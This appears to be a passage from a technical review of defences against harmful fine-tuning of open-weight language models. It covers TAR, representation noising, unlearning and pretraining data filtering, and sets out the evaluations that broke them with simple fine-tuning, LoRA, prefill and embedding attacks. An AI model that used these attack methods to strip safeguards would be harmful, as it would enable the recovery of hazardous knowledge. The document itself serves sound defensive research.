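Representation noising is meant to remove the harmful information that an attacker could recover by fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes three parts of the method's objective. One makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, another preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and the third pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, layer by layer. If the noise replaced the information, an attacker would have to teach the model the harmful material from scratch. The original paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), reports that the number of training samples strongly affects how well the defence works.

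Booster simulates an attack like TAR does, but only a single step of it. *Booster* (2024) starts from the observation that harmful fine-tuning works by lowering the loss on harmful answers, $h(\theta)$, and penalises the model if one step would lower it much. In simplified form, the training loss is

$$L=L_{safe}(\theta)+\lambda\big[h(\theta)-h(\theta-\alpha g)\big]$$

where $g$ is the direction in which $h$ rises fastest, $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step and $L_{safe}$ is the ordinary safety-training loss. If one step would reduce $h$ from 3.0 to 2.6, the term in brackets is 0.4. Training prefers weights from which the same step reaches only 2.9. This makes the loss flatter near the released weights, but an attacker who takes hundreds of steps soon leaves that region.

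### Small changes that reversed the verdict

The first claims for these defences were strong. The representation noising paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on tests with 28 "adversaries". Its current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, based on tests with up to 26 adversaries.

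Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the models that both teams had released. They mostly used attacks that the teams claimed their defences could withstand, and gave the attacker no access beyond fine-tuning. For TAR, they tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that were supposed to have lost knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used the biology part of WMDP, a set of four-option questions that test expert knowledge as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Guessing gives a score of about 25%.

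| Change to the test | Representation noising | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attack with different random seeds | At two of three learning rates, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model | The best of five runs exceeded 60% accuracy in all three attacks |
| Using standard training software | Attacks succeeded more often and more consistently | Attacks were generally more stable and successful |
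| Starting the training more gently | Not tested | The attack reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Training with LoRA instead of changing all weights | Not tested | The attack largely broke the defence |
| Training only on data without the restricted content | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Accuracy largely recovered |

The attack in the first row was simple. The original test of representation noising presented the training data in a fixed order, so the attack produced the same result every time. Shuffling the data gave the attacker several different attempts. As with repeated attempts at a text jailbreak, each extra run raises the chance of at least one success, but a success here is more useful to the attacker because the model stays broken for every later request.

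Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks on TAR had failed. In the first few steps, the gradients became extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When the researchers made the first steps smaller, the jump mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. Much of TAR's protection seems to have worked only at the beginning of an attack, although its developers had chosen their entropy loss partly to avoid this.

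The original TAR paper already included the LoRA result, but its main table reported an average over all 28 attacks. Only two of them used LoRA, and in the biology tests 20 were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset. If, for example, 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 65%, the mean is about 28%. That looks like near-perfect protection, even though an attacker can choose one of the two attacks that work.

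The last row also raises doubt about whether the defences removed the knowledge they targeted. Data that contain nothing about weapons cannot teach a model about weapons, so if training on them restores the model's answers, the model must already have had the knowledge. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither defence removed it. Even without fine-tuning, one TAR model's score on the biology questions rose from about 25% to above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters.

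TAR's developers released a second version without this weakness, after removing biology texts they had found in the data meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. However, the new model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Its answers had a perplexity of 16.4, measured with a separate language model, compared with 5.0 for the first version and 3.8 for the undefended model.

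Both versions had also lost much of their general ability. On a set of school-level mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 1.5% in the first version and 4.8% in the second. Both also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to weapons. On one test set the share of harmful answers rose from 22.2% to 58.3% in the first version and 32.2% in the second, and on another from 4.3% to 29.9% and 18.8%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the defence training undid some of the model's original refusal training. No attacker had fine-tuned the model for these tests, so a defence for the weight level had made the model less safe at the text level.

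This is consistent with the containment argument, because a test that includes only fine-tuning attacks doesn't measure the effect of text attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tamper resistance requires more than resistance to harmful fine-tuning, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later tested TAR and a newer safeguard, SEAM, and found such defences susceptible to simple attacks.

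Qi and colleagues allow that these defences may still make attacks harder or protect against accidental damage, and they ask developers to state which attacks a claim covers. They compare this to the certificate for a residential safe, which may specify that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

### A benchmark that searches for the best attack

In the re-evaluation, the result depended on settings that an attacker can change at will. TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, therefore searches over them. It covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, some in their raw form, some trained to follow instructions and five with an added defence. Each model faces nine attacks:

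- harmful fine-tuning of all weights, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, and harmful fine-tuning in French
- three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful training examples with a jailbreak-like framing or trigger
- harmless fine-tuning of all weights and harmless fine-tuning with LoRA
- an embedding attack, which leaves the weights unchanged

An optimisation program ran 40 trials with different training settings for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack. With 21 models and eight attacks, this produced 6,720 fine-tuned versions. The benchmark reports the highest StrongREJECT score among the versions that lost no more than 10% of their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a reasoning-heavy exam with ten options per question.

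The limit on lost accuracy matters because fine-tuning can also ruin a model, as in one example where accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Without the limit, the version that looks most harmful may be useless. The check is rough, though, because Hossain and colleagues used only 140 exam questions. An accuracy of 45% measured on that many questions has a standard error of about four points, nearly as large as the permitted loss of 4.5 points.

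All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case score (the highest across all the attacks) above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are average grades, not success rates. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of requests and its answers averaged roughly 4.8 out of 5 for both detail and persuasiveness, giving it an average score of 0.85.

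One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored almost as high, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains little by using a more sophisticated method.

Some apparent differences between models came from ability. The smallest raw Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, against 0.84 for the largest, but it refused almost as rarely, and its harmful answers were only less detailed and less convincing. Safety training had no consistent effect. Versions trained further after pretraining scored somewhat lower than the raw ones in the Qwen3 family but higher in the Llama family, because the further-trained Llama models were better at following instructions of any kind.

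The benchmark only covers models of up to eight billion parameters, but a smaller trial gave no sign that larger models are more resistant. Under harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its eight-billion version.

### Jailbreak defences under fine-tuning

The five defended models are all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Hossain and colleagues used the weights that each defence's developers had released. Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT), ReFAT and contrastive representation learning (CRL) all work on activations. CRL extends circuit breakers by pulling the activations for different harmful prompts close together, so that the model can't distinguish the prompts well enough to give a specific answer. TAR is the only defence that trained against changes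 to the weights.

| Defence | What the training covers | Worst-case StrongREJECT score | Requests refused after malicious tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 0.88 | 10% |
| Circuit breakers | Activations during harmful answers | Above 0.74 | 9–13% |
| LAT | Harmful changes to activations | Above 0.74 | 9–13% |
| ReFAT | Removal of the refusal direction | Above 0.74 | 9–13% |
| CRL | Activations for harmful prompts | 0.87 | 9–13% |
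| TAR | Simulated fine-tuning | 0.76 | 38% |

After malicious tampering, the four models with activation-level defences refused about as rarely as the undefended model. CRL and the undefended model both had an average score of 0.85 under malicious attacks. CRL did somewhat better than the undefended model after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 against 0.35, so it may offer some protection against accidental weakening of safeguards.

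These four defences had clear effects on text attacks in earlier tests. Hossain and colleagues tested CRL against both a text attack and fine-tuning. They wrote their own implementation and checked it with GCG, whose success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 15% to 5%. They then applied the same implementation to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and attacked both by fine-tuning. CRL had almost no effect on the fine-tuning attacks, with average scores within 0.04 of those for the undefended models.

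This is unsurprising given the training objectives. LAT and ReFAT simulate an attacker who changes the activations but leaves the weights unchanged, so the model learns to behave safely given those weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them the computation that produces the safe behaviour. Circuit breakers are trained without a simulated attacker, and their protection lies in a small set of additional weights, which further training can presumably counteract.

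ReFAT comes closest to a weight-level defence, because removing the refusal direction from the activations has the same effect as a simple edit to the weights. The benchmark's nine attacks don't include that edit. ReFAT may well resist it and still fail against fine-tuning, which can change the weights in any direction.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 and raised the share of refusals. But even before any attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for both CRL and the undefended model and 0.10 for random guessing. About eight percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model with such losses. The loss of ability may also explain part of the drop in the worst-case score, since StrongREJECT gives weak answers less credit, but the higher refusal rate suggests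 that it doesn't explain all of it.

An earlier version of TamperBench named CRL as a leading defence. In that version, the CRL model still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering, compared with 15% for the undefended model. The attacks in the final version used many more harmful training examples, and CRL's advantage disappeared. As with TAR, a stronger attack at the same access level changed the conclusion.

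### When the attacker has less to work with

Tests on released weights don't show whether the defences would do better on other models. Hossain and colleagues therefore applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the original papers' recommended settings, and searched again for the best attacks. The seven were CRL, TAR, Booster and four others that aim to make safety training last.

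Booster, CRL and two other defences were within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences reduced the Llama models' exam accuracy to 0.07–0.09, no better than guessing, and the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

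Faulty implementations of the defences could produce the same pattern, so the team checked each one with a simpler test, and most passed. Booster, for example, lowered the StrongREJECT score of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model from 0.18 to 0.03. RSN-Tune showed no benefit, but its original code showed none either.

Several of these methods were designed for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried a much shorter LoRA attack in which only a small part of the training data was harmful, and tuned the settings of two defences to resist it. Tuning reduced Booster's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the raw Llama-3-8B. A simplified version of TAR, whose simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64, improved from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full LoRA attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

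Tuned defences also harmed model performance less in five of six cases. For instance, Booster lowered the exam accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14 with the original settings and by 0.08 with the tuned ones.

The weakened attack resembles what a customer can do through a hosted fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the length of training and screen out obviously harmful data. Booster might be worth using there, at least on some models. With open weights, nobody can limit how long an attacker trains, so the main question is how long a defence lasts. A single final score doesn't show this, so *TamperTest*, another benchmark, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other teams support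 only several hundred.

### Why embedding attacks looked mild

In TamperBench, the embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little on models with seven or eight billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Schwinn and Geisler's earlier result, a 100% success rate using the same method on two models of that size with circuit breakers.

Part of the explanation is how thoroughly each team searched for attack settings. TamperBench ran 40 trials of its fine-tuning attacks per model and counted the best one. Its embedding attack used one fixed set-up from Schwinn and Geisler's work, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. Settings that worked well on their models may work badly on others. The comparison is therefore uneven and probably understates what a well-tuned embedding attack could do.

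The scoring differs even more. The 100% figure is the share of requests for which at least one of several answers was harmful, whereas TamperBench averages grades between 0 and 1. If an attack produces a harmful answer half the time, and those answers average 0.8 while the rest score 0, its average score is 0.4. That looks low next to the scores for fine-tuning, but an attacker who generates several answers per request could break nearly all the requests.

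Schwinn and Geisler's figures for a single answer, 57.2% and 51.7%, are the closer comparison. If each success scored 1 and each failure 0, they would correspond to average scores of 0.57 and 0.52, well below the 0.8 or more that harmful fine-tuning typically reaches. The two teams also used different harmful requests and judges, so their results are unlikely to match exactly. TamperBench's result doesn't suggest that these models resist embedding attacks. But for someone who has the weights and can fine-tune, embedding attacks take more resources than fine-tuning to get harmful answers.

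## What weight-level tests reveal about text-level robustness

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training reduce text jailbreaks, but neither held up against fine-tuning in TamperBench. Users of hosted models with private weights can only send text, but developers can still test these models by tampering with the weights. Such tests are useful if models that break easily under tampering also tend to break under text attacks that nobody has invented yet.

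Che and colleagues designed a study around this possibility. They compare the study to structural engineering, where a building must withstand loads several times larger than those expected in use. Tampering also takes little compute. Their version of GCG needed at least 5,120 forward passes per attack, while none of their fine-tuning attacks ran for more than 50 training steps.

### Unlearning and how to measure it

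Most of the study concerns unlearning. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it would need to answer, whereas unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model and leave everything else intact. The developer collects a forget set, which is text on the unwanted subject, and a retain set of other text, and then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L_{forget}(\theta)+\lambda L_{retain}(\theta)$$

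The forget loss is low when the model performs badly on the forget set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to preserving other abilities. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. GradDiff makes the model worse at predicting the forget text, and RMU pushes the activations for that text towards a random vector. Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, also acts on activations. ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and PB&J removes parts of the activations that matter for the forget set but not for other text.

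Che and colleagues measured the result by accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the four-option biology questions that Qi and colleagues used in their re-evaluation. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers 70% correctly, and perfect unlearning would reduce this to about 25%, the rate for guessing. An attack succeeds to the extent that it raises accuracy again, so the score is not an attack success rate and does not measure refusals.

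It is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, so an attack that raises a model from 25% to 46% may have restored only its ability to guess.

A model can also score badly because it no longer works at all. Che and colleagues therefore combine the loss of biology knowledge with the loss of general ability in an unlearning score:

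$$S=\frac{\big[A(M)-A(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{A(M)-0.25}$$

$M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned model, $A$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and $U$ is a weighted average of scores on three general tests. A score of 1 would mean that $A$ fell to the guessing rate with no drop in $U$. Representation rerouting lowered $A$ from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ by only 0.01, so its score is $(0.44-0.01)/0.45$, or 0.96. TAR, the defence that trains against simulated fine-tuning, lowered $A$ almost as much, to 0.28, but it also lowered $U$ by 0.38, so its score is 0.09.

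### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The team applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight points during training. They also included a TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, for a total of 65 models.

Five of the attacks changed only the input: GCG, two other automated searches for strings, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. The six tampering attacks were changes to embeddings, changes to activations, pruning (which deletes the weights that seem least important), fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one with LoRA and one that changed all the weights. Each attack had to use the same string or change for every question, so it could not succeed by forcing the right answer to a single question.

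The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best version of each method.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
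| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

For representation rerouting, the best of the five input attacks raised accuracy by two percentage points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. GradDiff and TAR often failed to produce fluent text. For the other six methods, which left a usable model, accuracy stayed at or below 39% under input attacks but reached at least 57% under tampering. The knowledge was easy to recover, although someone who tested only with text would have concluded that most of it was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples from biology papers without hazardous content raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

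The first row reverses the order, with 75% under the best input attack and 71% under the best tampering attack. By the containment argument, the tampering attacks therefore missed the worst case.

### What the tampering results predict

To see how the attacks relate, Che and colleagues recorded how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's accuracy, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that reproduce most of the differences in a table of numbers. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, and Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. Part of that 89% reflects redundancy among the five input attacks, whose results correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks generally correlated less, both with each other and with the input attacks.

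Milder tampering best predicted how well text attacks would work. Models that lost their unlearning after pruning, fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, or changes to embeddings or activations also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of how well text attacks would work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks.

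The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran a harder test, using a proprietary text attack that only authors affiliated with the institute could access. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, though pruning and fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text were still somewhat predictive.

A strong tampering attack is a poor way to choose between unlearning methods for a hosted model. Across the eight methods in the table, the correlation between the tampering and text-attack columns is only about 0.26, and close to zero without TAR. Among the six usable models, RMU did best under tampering, but three others did better under text attacks.

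Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results are useful to an evaluator who already has results for some text attacks. They used linear regression to predict how well the strongest text attack would work, and tested each prediction on an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions explained about 59% and 69% of the variation, respectively.

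The way they chose the predictors may account for part of this gain, because both figures are for the best combination of attacks. Five text attacks were available as predictors at any one time, which allows five combinations of four. Adding the six tampering attacks raises that to 330, including the original five. The best of the 330 can't be worse than the best of those five, and it may well be better by luck.

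The authors think their test is more likely to understate the value of tampering than to overstate it. The two most effective text attacks correlated at 0.88, so an evaluator who has one can predict the other fairly well without tampering, but a new attack might resemble neither. Both points are reasonable, and the data don't show how much each matters.

Even within the experiment, tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average, rather than worst-case, success of text attacks. They also predicted little about the models' performance on a different biology test from the institute. Learning how a model fails on one set of questions may not help much with another.

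### From a group of models to a single model

A correlation across a group of models can mislead a developer who has to decide about a single model. With a correlation of 0.83, the typical prediction error is $\sqrt{1-0.83^2}$, or 0.56, times the standard deviation across models. If the gains from text attacks have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, predictions for a new model will typically be off by about 5.6 points, and occasionally by more than 11. A model can therefore look safe in tampering tests and still be unusually vulnerable to text attacks.

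A guarantee would have to cover every permitted attack on that one model. The result for the original Llama model shows that a few short fine-tuning runs don't establish the worst case.

The count of 64 out of 65 has similar limits. Even if the 65 models were independent, one exception would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and the five exceptions for the institute's attack with a rate of up to 17%. But the models aren't independent, because the versions of each method come from the same training run and every model started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper acknowledges this and uses its p-values only as a rough description of the data. For a developer with a new unlearning method, the relevant sample is closer to eight methods than to 65 models, and there is no evidence for other base models.

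For a hosted model, a bad tampering result shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not that a prompt can bring it out. A good result is more reassuring, provided the attack was thorough and the model still works. None of the eight methods achieved a good result under those conditions.

### Nine models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison for jailbreaks on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, grading responses with StrongREJECT. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, including versions with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. The ninth had been trained to comply with everything.

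Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five input attacks on every model except the one that already complied. But there was no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of these single-message attacks. With only nine models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

Tampering results did correlate with the success of Cascade, Haize Labs' proprietary multi-turn attack. However, fine-tuning did not generally do better than Cascade, the strongest text attack in this experiment, so it did not provide the cautious upper estimate that it had in the unlearning experiment. The fine-tuning attacks used only 2 to 16 steps on at most 64 examples, and TamperBench's results suggest that a more thorough search would have done better. An evaluator who wants to use fine-tuning as an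 upper estimate needs to search more thoroughly than this.

### Making unlearning harder to reverse

The experiments so far used tampering as a test. A related possibility is that a defence which hardens the weights also protects against prompts. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied adversarial training to the weights during unlearning:

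$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho} L_{forget}(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda L_{retain}(\theta)$$

The formula resembles the one that Mądry and colleagues used for images, but the attacker's change $\delta$ applies to the weights instead of the input. It stands for relearning, in which an attacker fine-tunes the model on a little of the forgotten material. Solving the inner problem exactly would be impractical, so the method takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction of the gradient $g$ of the forget loss. The bracket is then approximately

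$$L_{forget}(\theta)+\rho\lVert g\rVert_2$$

This penalises steep slopes. Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1.0, but the gradient has length 20 at one and 2 at the other. With $\rho=0.01$, the bracket is 1.20 for the first and 1.02 for the second, so training favours the second, where a small change to the weights affects the loss less. The technique is called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and was originally designed to help models perform well on new data.

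Fan, Jia and colleagues combined sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes the forget text less likely than it was in the original model. Unlearning reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 26% with or without SAM. After one round of relearning on 20 examples, accuracy was 43% without SAM and 30% with it. After three rounds, it was 63% without SAM and 41% with it. But one round on 60 examples raised accuracy to 55% even with SAM, so SAM delayed relearning without preventing it. SAM barely helped when combined with RMU, where accuracy after one round on 20 examples was 61% without SAM and 58% with it.

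The team also attacked the models with an improved version of GCG. The resulting adversarial string undid much of the plain NPO unlearning but had no effect on the SAM version. A version trained against random changes to the weights, instead of the most damaging ones, also resisted it. To explain this, the team compared the unlearned models' token probabilities with those of the original model. SAM had substantially changed the probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer, while plain NPO had hardly changed them. Plain NPO's small effect on these early tokens resembles the weakness that prefill attacks exploit.

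### Robust or unable to answer

Another possible explanation for the result on text attacks is that the SAM model can no longer write coherent answers about biology. In the examples that Fan, Jia and colleagues print, it responds to the attack with no meaningful text. Losing that ability would make the model hard to jailbreak, but not safer in any useful sense.

A later benchmark by some of the same researchers supports this concern. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 unlearning methods with written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. On the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, NPO and RMU scored similarly on a multiple-choice exam, at 72% and 76%. On mathematics problems with written solutions, the RMU model scored 90% and the NPO model 0%. The paper suggests that such damage may explain why NPO and similar methods did comparatively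 well against jailbreaks. It also notes that Che and colleagues measured robustness only by multiple choice.

Fan, Wang and colleagues compared three attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: relearning on forget-set text, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and the improved GCG. Robustness to GCG followed robustness to relearning more closely than robustness to unrelated fine-tuning. They attribute this to relearning and GCG both directly targeting the forgotten subject. Extra measures against tampering, such as SAM and TAR, usually helped against GCG too, but latent adversarial training did not consistently improve on plain RMU.

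This appears to conflict with Che and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on unrelated text was among the better predictors of how well text attacks work. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Che and colleagues included many partly trained versions of each model and used several text attacks, while Fan, Wang and colleagues compared 12 finished models under one attack. Fan, Wang and colleagues also ran the unrelated fine-tuning for longer, at 250 steps instead of 50, and used different data. Until somebody varies these one at a time, it won't be clear which kind of fine-tuning a developer should use to anticipate text attacks.

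SAM looks less robust under other text attacks. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) compares unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B under a multi-turn attack, prefill and AutoDAN. It also introduces PRISM, which combines SAM with training against changes to activations. The table shows attack success rates, with prefill at two lengths.

| Model | Multi-turn attack | Prefill, 15 tokens | Prefill, 20 tokens | AutoDAN |
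|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.2% | 38.2% | 38.6% | 17.8% |
| NPO | 21.9% | 31.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| NPO with SAM | 24.1% | 32.5% | 30.7% | 0.6% |
| PRISM | 19.6% | 29.3% | 27.9% | 0% |

Adding SAM to NPO gave no extra protection against any of these attacks, and against the multi-turn attack the result was almost the same as for the original model. PRISM did somewhat better, which suggests that hardening the weights alone is not enough. But all three unlearned models refused every XSTest prompt, compared with 88% for the original, so PRISM's small advantage came with refusing all the harmless requests too.

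The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) nevertheless lists resistance to jailbreaks among the benefits of smoothing, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. SAM helped against optimised strings in the team's own tests, but it has not shown a benefit against prefill or conversational attacks.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Relearning is quick partly because unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge at all. They filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

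The filter first searches each document for a list of specialist terms. About 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. The strictest version removes the rest. In the milder version, a small language model decides which of them to keep during the last stage of training. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

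To reduce the effect of guessing, they discarded the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model doesn't see the options together and has to assign the highest probability to the right answer. On this second test, the filtered models performed no better than chance.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore their knowledge either, whereas it quickly undid circuit breakers. The researchers note that 10,000 steps still takes little computation for an attacker who can already run 100. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost more than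 $200,000.

The same models also resisted text attacks better than the unfiltered model. Filtering did better on average than circuit breakers against a string optimised to work on all questions. When the prompt contained 16 solved example questions, filtering did worse than circuit breakers but better than no defence. Attacks on activations were surprisingly effective with multiple choice, perhaps because they improved the models' guessing, but had little success in the harder format.

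This is the best evidence that a defence can hold at several access levels at once. An optimised string, a change to activations and a short fine-tuning run are all meant to bring out knowledge the model already has, so they can recover little if the model never learned it.

### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A text attacker can get around filtering by providing the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one, because filtering had removed specific facts but not the ability to read a passage and use it.

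A model can resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning and still fail when someone adds a paragraph to the prompt. An attacker who has the weights can add that paragraph too.

How much this matters depends on who finds the passage. The study notes that an attacker who has already found the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats it. The risk seems greater if the model can search the literature itself and combine what it finds, but the study's multiple-choice test did not measure that.

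Circuit breakers, by contrast, stopped the models from using the abstract, but fine-tuning could remove them. Models with both defences resisted the abstract on its own and also did better against example questions and changes to activations. No model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract. As with the image classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh tested, robustness to two attacks separately did not extend to their combination.

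Filtering also works only when the harm requires rare knowledge. Earlier researchers filtered toxic or generally harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes less robust to text attacks than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such family of models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. A phishing email requires little more than fluent writing, so no filter could make a useful model unable to write one.

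The experiments covered one subject and used fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The results therefore don't show how filtering interacts with a chatbot's refusal training, or how well it works against skilled human attackers in conversation.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work has focused on making the missing knowledge harder to teach. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in Rathi and Radford's experiments, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. It describes the durability of filtering in specialised biology models, and how that durability changes with model size,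 as still untested.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter medical documents out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Every 50 training steps, they also take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measure how much medical text an attacker needs for fine-tuning before the model predicts such text as well as a model trained without a filter.

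For a model with about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million fine-tuning tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering plus RMU, and 2.09 million after DETER. DETER's advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The measure covers learning through fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the model could still use a medical passage supplied in a prompt, as the filtered biology models did.

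## Which access levels benchmarks and developers test

Most jailbreak evaluations test prompts but not changes to the model, which is the opposite gap to Glarou and Jaggi's. Two large surveys help explain why readers often miss this gap. Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 studies of prompt security, in a collection they last updated in May 2026. Xu and colleagues compared 34 attacks and 20 defences in a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

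### How the surveys record access

Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks, of which 25 need only the target's public interface, three also use a substitute model, and six need full access to the target. All six use that access to find a better prompt, so every attack on the list reaches the model as text.

Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning and prefill to study jailbreaks that come from the model's own behaviour, "rather than from external manipulations". That is a reasonable way to narrow a study, but five of their ten target models have public weights, so anyone running those five can use both methods.

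They also classify defences by the access the defender needs. Eight of the 20 need only the model's inputs and outputs, and 12 need its internals. These figures don't describe the attacker's access. Circuit breakers, for example, count as a white-box defence because the developer has to change the weights. That doesn't mean they withstand an attacker who can also change the weights.

Hong and colleagues began by sorting attack studies into black-box and white-box. Their white-box category includes both searches for adversarial strings and malicious fine-tuning, although these two attacks need very different defences. Their black-box category includes attacks that manipulate how the model picks its next token, although the authors call that setting grey-box. So even a full count of the 272 studies under these two labels wouldn't show how many had tested embeddings, activations or weights.

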